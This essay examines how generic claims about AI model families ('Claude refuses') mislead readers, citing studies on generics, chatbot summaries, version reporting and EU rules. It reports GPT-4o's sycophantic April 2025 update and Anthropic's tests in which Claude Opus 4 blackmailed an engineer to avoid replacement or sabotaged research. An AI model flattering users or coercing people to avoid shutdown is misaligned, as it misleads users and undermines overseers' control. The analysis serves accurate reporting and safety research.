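| Importance (0 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.54 | 5.27 |
| Likely to hold for people of diverse backgrounds (0 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
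| Size of the study (1 to 7) | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Share of such people who would benefit | 54.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The past tense made no significant difference to any of the ratings. The word "some" lowered three of them slightly but significantly, and had no clear effect on the rating for diverse backgrounds. Participants who read that some stroke patients recover arm use still expected about half of them to do so.

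Clelland and Haigh worry that members of the public may take generic headlines to apply to everyone, but their participants expected only 54% of patients to benefit, compared with the 95% that people inferred for lorches. This is probably because people know that treatments often fail, whereas they have never heard of lorches. So readers don't always take a generic to mean that almost every case will fit.

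### Laypeople, scientists and chatbots

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how different groups read the same scientific claims. The researchers surveyed 192 laypeople, defined as people with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the companies' websites.

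Each participant rated 18 conclusions from recent articles in psychology and medicine, and saw each conclusion in only one of three wordings: a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), the past tense ("reduced"), or a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests that". They used five-point scales to rate how broadly the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it, which the researchers call its impact. The table shows how many points higher or lower the other wordings scored than the generic.

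| Rating | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

All six differences are statistically significant, though those in credibility and impact are small. A writer therefore risks little by changing a claim to the past tense, since readers see it as narrower and, if anything, slightly more believable.

The groups differed from each other more than these averages suggest. The next table shows how each group rated the generics compared with laypeople.

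| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but both chatbots gave higher ones. The researchers treat a chatbot's rating only as evidence of how the model responds to this kind of sentence, not as a belief.

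They had also expected the wording to affect scientists less than laypeople, but psychologists and biomedical researchers were more sensitive to the past tense. A rough estimate from the published results and group sizes is that the past tense lowered laypeople's breadth ratings by a quarter of a point and psychologists' by three-quarters of a point, and hardly changed the chatbots' ratings. This fits Clelland and Haigh's finding that the past tense made no difference to members of the public. Laypeople, who most need a warning about a claim's limits, seem the least likely to notice one conveyed by verb tense.

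Two things could explain why scientists read generics more narrowly. They may assume that everyone in the field knows the usual limits, and so read a generic as already hedged. If so, adding a hedge or changing the tense should make little difference to them. Or they may be wary of broad claims in their own field, and so notice when a writer avoids one. The strong effect of the past tense favours the second explanation.

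Peters and colleagues think this caution depends on knowing the particular field, because people with higher degrees in other subjects didn't differ significantly from laypeople. That evidence is thin because the study included only 20 other scientists and 19 other experts. These scientists' breadth ratings were 0.23 points below laypeople's, which may be a real difference, but the sample is too small to establish it. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they already knew the findings, and they presented the sentences without the articles they came from.

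At the end, participants were asked to choose the best wording for a statistically significant result about an imaginary treatment, XYZ. Of those who chose, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it in only 4%, although both chatbots rated generics highly.

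The study's abstract names the two chatbots but later says that "large language models" rated generics even higher than laypeople did. Someone who repeats only that part could easily imply that the result applies to every language model. Even the name ChatGPT-5 doesn't identify a snapshot, and the researchers acknowledge that the websites used settings the providers don't disclose.

### How a chatbot's summary widens a claim

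Many people now learn about research from a chatbot's summary, which may make broader claims than the original. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates of overgeneralisation in the study describe older models.

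The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: generics, results in the present tense, and recommendations. They checked whether the summaries contained these more often than the originals did, but didn't judge whether the original conclusions were justified.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was asked only to summarize them, 65 of its summaries contained one. Also telling the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80.

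| Model | Increase in texts with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 to 73 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 to 60 points |
| DeepSeek | 26 to 67 points |
| Claude models | −1 to 20 points |

The ranges cover different prompts and, for Claude, different versions. None of the three Claude versions differed significantly from the original abstracts, so even "chatbots overgeneralise" is too broad a summary of these results. The odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was 0 rather than 0.7, a value that many people assume is close to ChatGPT's default.

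Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a medical news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

The most common change was from a statement with a quantity to a generic, which can turn a result about one version into a claim about a whole family. Suppose only one of Larch's four snapshots refused to name drug doses, and a chatbot makes all three kinds of change when it summarises the report.

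| Change | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| None | "One of Larch's four snapshots refused to name drug doses in our March test." |
| Leaves out the quantity and the test | "Larch refused to name drug doses." |
| Switches to the present tense | "Larch refuses to name drug doses." |
| Adds a recommendation | "Clinics that want an assistant to withhold doses should choose Larch." |

The second sentence could still be read as a report about the snapshot that refused. The third suggests that the other three snapshots would also refuse, though they named the doses. Peters and Chin-Yee used texts from science and medical journals and didn't measure how often chatbots leave out a model's version, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how common cases like this example would be.

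### From animals and medicines to model names

Participants in these experiments read about invented animals, groups of people, treatments and findings in psychology. None of the sentences had a name like "GPT-4" or "Claude" as its subject, so the results apply to such sentences only by analogy.

Unlike "lorches", which is plural and suggests many animals, "Claude" is singular, so a reader of "Claude refuses" may imagine one assistant and never think about versions. Such a reader would apply the claim to every version without estimating how many refuse. Readers also have a second percentage to estimate, the share of requests that a version refuses, which has no counterpart for purple feathers.

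Familiarity probably matters too. Someone who has never used a particular model is much like a participant reading about lorches. A daily user has seen the model's mistakes and exceptions, and may treat claims about it more like headlines about treatments. Knowing that versions differ may not be enough to make readers cautious, however, since Cella and colleagues' participants gave equally high estimates for groups of people and for animals.

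Software developers who work with snapshots and aliases may read claims about models as cautiously as psychologists read claims about psychology. They could then make the mistake that Peters and colleagues warn scientists about, by using a generic and assuming that other readers will understand its limits. A developer who writes "Claude refuses this" in a public post may mean the snapshot in one product, but most readers won't know which product.

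Readers may also expect the behaviour to last. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, which reviews research on how people talk about social groups, says that generics convey stable and enduring qualities. This expectation is riskier for a model family than for an animal, because a company can replace a model within months.

### One claim in four wordings

Suppose a tester sends 50 requests for drug doses to one Larch snapshot on March 20, 2026, and it refuses 42 of them. The tester could report this result in several ways.

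| Wording | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Bare family name | "Larch refuses to name drug doses." |
| Past tense | "Larch refused to name drug doses." |
| Named snapshot with date | "On March 20, 2026, larch-2026-03-10 refused to name drug doses." |
| Numerical rate | "Larch refused 84% of requests to name drug doses." |

The bare family name should produce the broadest interpretation. Readers who don't know Larch may expect a refusal almost every time, as people did with lorches, while readers who know that assistants are inconsistent will probably expect fewer refusals. The tester would have had little reason to reject the sentence even if the snapshot had refused only half the requests, so readers can't infer the refusal rate from the tester's sentence. A chatbot that rates the sentence will probably judge it to apply more broadly than people do.

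Putting a claim in the past tense should make specialists read it more narrowly but make little difference to the public. The effect might be larger for claims about models than for claims about treatments, because "Larch refused" can describe a single refusal, whereas "exercise helped teens" already describes a group. The past tense could also mislead readers into concluding that Larch has stopped refusing. One of Peters and colleagues' participants thought "was an effective treatment" might mean that the treatment no longer works.

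The experiments don't directly test the effect of a snapshot name and a date. The closest evidence comes from DeJesus and colleagues, whose participants were more sensitive to wording when a title limited its claim in more than one way, for example by using the past tense and adding "under certain circumstances". The third sentence has a past-tense verb, a date and an identifier, so it should seem narrower than the second. But a reader who doesn't know what a snapshot is may think larch-2026-03-10 is just Larch's full name. The sentence also omits the rate, so readers could still assume the snapshot refused every request.

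A numerical rate should correct that assumption. In Cimpian and colleagues' experiments, the prevalence people inferred from a sentence with "most" was no higher than the prevalence they required to accept it, and an exact percentage leaves even less to infer. But the fourth sentence doesn't say which version the tester used, so readers may apply the 84% to every version.

People may also leave out the number when they repeat the claim. Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which both children and adults tended to misremember statements such as "all bees have five eyes" as generics. People may remember "84%" differently from "all", but the rate could also be lost in summaries, because chatbots often drop quantities.

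The tester can avoid most of these problems by combining the last two wordings: "On March 20, 2026, larch-2026-03-10 refused 42 of 50 requests to name drug doses." This is less suitable for a headline than "Larch refuses to name drug doses" because it is longer. The tester could still put the snapshot and the count in the title or the first line of the report, since many people will read only that far and some summaries will draw on nothing else.

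## How family-level claims mislead users, journalists and policymakers

Even a tester who records the snapshot, the date and the count can't control how other people report the result. A researcher turns the test log into a paper, a journalist turns the paper into a headline, and an official's adviser turns the headline into a line in a briefing. The table shows how this could happen to an X-ray test of Larch, an invented model family.

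| Document | Sentence | What its subject covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | "On March 20, larch-2026-03-10 found 81 of 100 fractures." | One snapshot |
| Paper | "Larch 3 found 81% of fractures." | All snapshots of one generation |
| Headline | "Larch finds broken bones." | All Larch models, including small and future ones |
| Briefing | "AI can read X-rays." | All developers' models |

None of these steps is unusual. Headlines have to be short, and a minister may not care which company made the model. But a hospital manager who reads the briefing and buys the cheapest Larch model has no evidence about the model she bought. She could trace the claim back to the paper, but if the researchers didn't name the snapshot they tested, she would need the log to identify it.

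### How often medical papers give the version

Researchers often leave it out. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

| Detail | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 246 (100%) |
| Full prompts | 101 (41.1%) |
| Date of access | 88 (35.8%) |
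| Exact version | 68 (27.6%) |
| Number of attempts | 56 (22.8%) |

At most 156 studies gave the version or the date (68 + 88, if none gave both), so at least 90 gave neither. More studies tested GPT-4 (153) than any other model. That name covered several snapshots, so a radiologist who reads that "GPT-4" did well often can't tell which snapshot was tested.

A date can partly make up for a missing version, but only if the provider publishes when its aliases changed.

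In July 2024, researchers published a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models. The share of radiology studies that gave the exact version was 26.6% before that date and 28.7% after it, which is not a significant change. Suh and colleagues point out that papers published soon after the checklist had probably been written too early to follow it, so these figures don't show that it failed.

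An earlier review, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), found even less detail in 137 studies of chatbots' health advice identified in October 2023. Only one study fully described the model version, and 54 (39.4%) gave the date of the queries. "Fully described" may be a stricter standard than the one in the radiology review, so the two reviews don't show that reporting has improved.

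Some researchers may never have seen a model identifier to report. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, found that 24 used the models through websites. Eighteen of the 30 gave either the version or the date of access.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o without announcing it, so ChatGPT's users could not tell from the name that the model was different. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

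| April 2025 | What ChatGPT users got as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Before Thursday 24 | The earlier version |
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | The earlier version or the update, as the rollout progressed |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | The update |
| Late Sunday night | The update with a revised system prompt |
| From Monday 28, for about 24 hours | The update or the earlier version, as the rollback progressed |
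| After the rollback | The earlier version |

Someone who had used GPT-4o for months might reasonably have said "GPT-4o gives me honest feedback on my plans". That user had tested only versions from before April 24, but by that weekend the name also covered the updated model. The user could have wrongly assumed that GPT-4o's praise was still as informative as before.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the user's plans are good, and the earlier version praises 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The update praises 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones. The probability that a plan is good, given that the model praised it, is then:

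Earlier version: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20) = 80%

Update: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Praise from the updated model is right little more than half the time, but a user who doesn't know about the update would still trust it as if it were right four times in five.

Few users could have known about the update, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and didn't announce it. The company later admitted that its release notes had too little detail about what had changed. By its count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

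OpenAI itself had drawn too broad a conclusion from its tests of a GPT-4o update. The update did well in most of the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, so although it was true that "the new GPT-4o did well in testing", this was not evidence about whether the model flattered users.

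People could also make the opposite mistake by concluding from that weekend's replies that "GPT-4o flatters everyone", because by the middle of the week OpenAI had withdrawn the version that produced them. The claim did have some basis, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and Kirgis and colleagues still found a great deal of flattery from ChatGPT-4o through the API months after the rollback.

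### Claude and blackmail

Reports that Claude blackmails people go back to a test that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. The company put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional workplace and gave it emails implying that another system would soon replace it. The emails also contained compromising personal information about the engineer in charge of the replacement. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the information if the replacement went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, noted that this attracted a lot of media attention.

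Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stressed it had deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm. In real use, a model would usually have other options, such as raising concerns with someone.

A headline such as "Claude blackmails people" omits the model version and the artificial test setting. People also readily generalise striking behaviour such as blackmail from a few cases. Readers could wrongly infer that Claude had blackmailed real users, or that any later Claude model would blackmail someone in the same test.

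Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a follow-up from May 2026, reports that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so in this evaluation. A reader who learned in 2025 that "Claude blackmails" and still believed it a year later was wrong about all of those newer models, at least in the situation Anthropic tested.

Even "Claude 4" is a loose description of what Anthropic tested. The extended version of the follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), says that "Claude 4 chose to blackmail", but also that Opus 4 was more prone to this sort of misbehaviour than Sonnet 4, from the same generation.

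In a related test, Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. Many companies give their assistants other names, so a rate measured under the name "Claude" may not apply to those deployments.

The newer claim, "Claude no longer blackmails", can also mislead readers. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios like those in the tests. Across three tests, for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

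Training a model on scenarios like those in a test may teach it to behave well only in the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model with this training, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general than the same score from Opus 4.5.

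Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the tests from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma. Because these conversations were so unlike the tests, the improvement is more likely to apply elsewhere, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

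Journalists can report such results accurately without using identifiers. The Jerusalem Post wrote that newer Claude systems, "beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5", had stopped blackmailing in tests. This tells readers which model the change began with and that the evidence comes from tests.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A famous 2023 claim about GPT-4 came to be repeated without the model version or the comparison group behind it. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues reported that a preliminary version of GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use. That was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. OpenAI announced that GPT-4's score was around the top 10% of test takers.

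*Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) examines which test takers were used to estimate GPT-4's percentile. The estimate appeared to rely on February test takers in Illinois. Many of them had already failed the exam in July, and February candidates score much lower than test takers in general. Martínez also estimated the percentile of the same performance among other groups.

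| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez replicated GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the essays had been graded. Compared with people who passed, and so could become lawyers, GPT-4 was about average overall and near the bottom on essays. "GPT-4 passed the bar exam" is therefore better supported than "GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers", which many people could have inferred from OpenAI's announcement.

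The name "GPT-4" later covered models that this study hadn't tested, including speech-to-text models that can't write a legal essay. A law firm that bought one of the later chat models might well have got one that could pass, but it couldn't have learned that from the study. Even in 2023, leaving out the comparison group was probably more misleading than leaving out the version.

### When the European Commission counts two versions as one model

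Policymakers need to decide which versions count as one model because companies have legal duties for each model. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for the most advanced ones, classified as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

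Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any further development by the provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Other companies that modify the model come under a different rule, based on how much computation they use.

| Who modifies the model | How the Commission treats the result |
|---|---|
| The provider, or someone acting on its behalf | The same model, however much its behaviour changes |
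| Another company, using up to a third of the original training computation | Normally no new provider |
| Another company, using more than a third | That company normally becomes the provider of the modified model |

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ to cross the threshold. The provider's own updates have no threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* explains that, under an earlier draft, a provider that used more than a third of the original computation to change its own model would have created a new one. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the final version applies the threshold only to other companies.

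By this standard, the April update to GPT-4o and the version before it would count as the same model if OpenAI trained both from the same pre-trained model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two would also count as one model, although they respond very differently to advanced cybersecurity requests.

Suppose a provider assesses a model in March, finds that its systemic risks are acceptable, and updates it in June. An official could truthfully say in July that "the provider has assessed this model", because both versions are legally the same model. But the provider tested only the March version, so its finding may not hold for the June version.

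The guidelines don't support that inference either. The Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. If a provider persuades the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, it must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

There is a good case for such a broad definition of a model, because providers constantly retrain, compress and merge models, and it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. The definition also makes it clear that the provider remains responsible after each update. But it is a mistake to treat a definition meant to establish responsibility as evidence of how the current version behaves.

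The threshold for other companies, a third of the original computation, is more questionable. Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) say they have seen further training quickly change a model's capabilities with far less. Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice also supports this. The Commission calls its threshold only indicative, and the actual test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. A company that relies on the threshold alone could miss such a change.

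In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring changes in behaviour directly, by comparing the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in an average score. If two versions each get 80 out of 100 questions right, they may fail the same 20 or entirely different ones. In the second case, one version is right and the other wrong on 40 questions. The study was done for the Commission's research centre but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

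This would be better evidence than computation is of whether an old safety finding still applies, but it takes much more testing. It also wouldn't settle how different a model must be to count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this question has no objective answer, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

### When a broader name is better

Naming the exact version can also mislead. If journalists had reported only that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, companies might have thought they could avoid the problem by choosing a competitor's model. Anthropic's researchers told Fortune that the similar results across developers suggested "a more fundamental risk". "AI models" was a better subject for that finding than "Claude Opus 4", as long as the report also described the artificial setting.

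Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in the science fiction in its pre-training data. Other developers' models were probably trained on much of the same fiction, which could explain why the behaviour was so widespread. A shared cause makes it more reasonable to expect the behaviour in untested models, at least until their developers train them to avoid it, as Anthropic did.

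Snapshot identifiers help researchers repeat a test, but most ChatGPT users couldn't have used one in April 2025. A warning that "GPT-4o has been flattering people since Friday" would have helped them more, because they would have known which replies to distrust.

A claim about a family can be precise if it says where the property begins. Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score covers many versions without listing them. But readers need to know that "since" refers to release order, not version number. Sonnet 4.5 has the same number as Haiku 4.5, but it came out a few weeks earlier, so the statement doesn't cover it.
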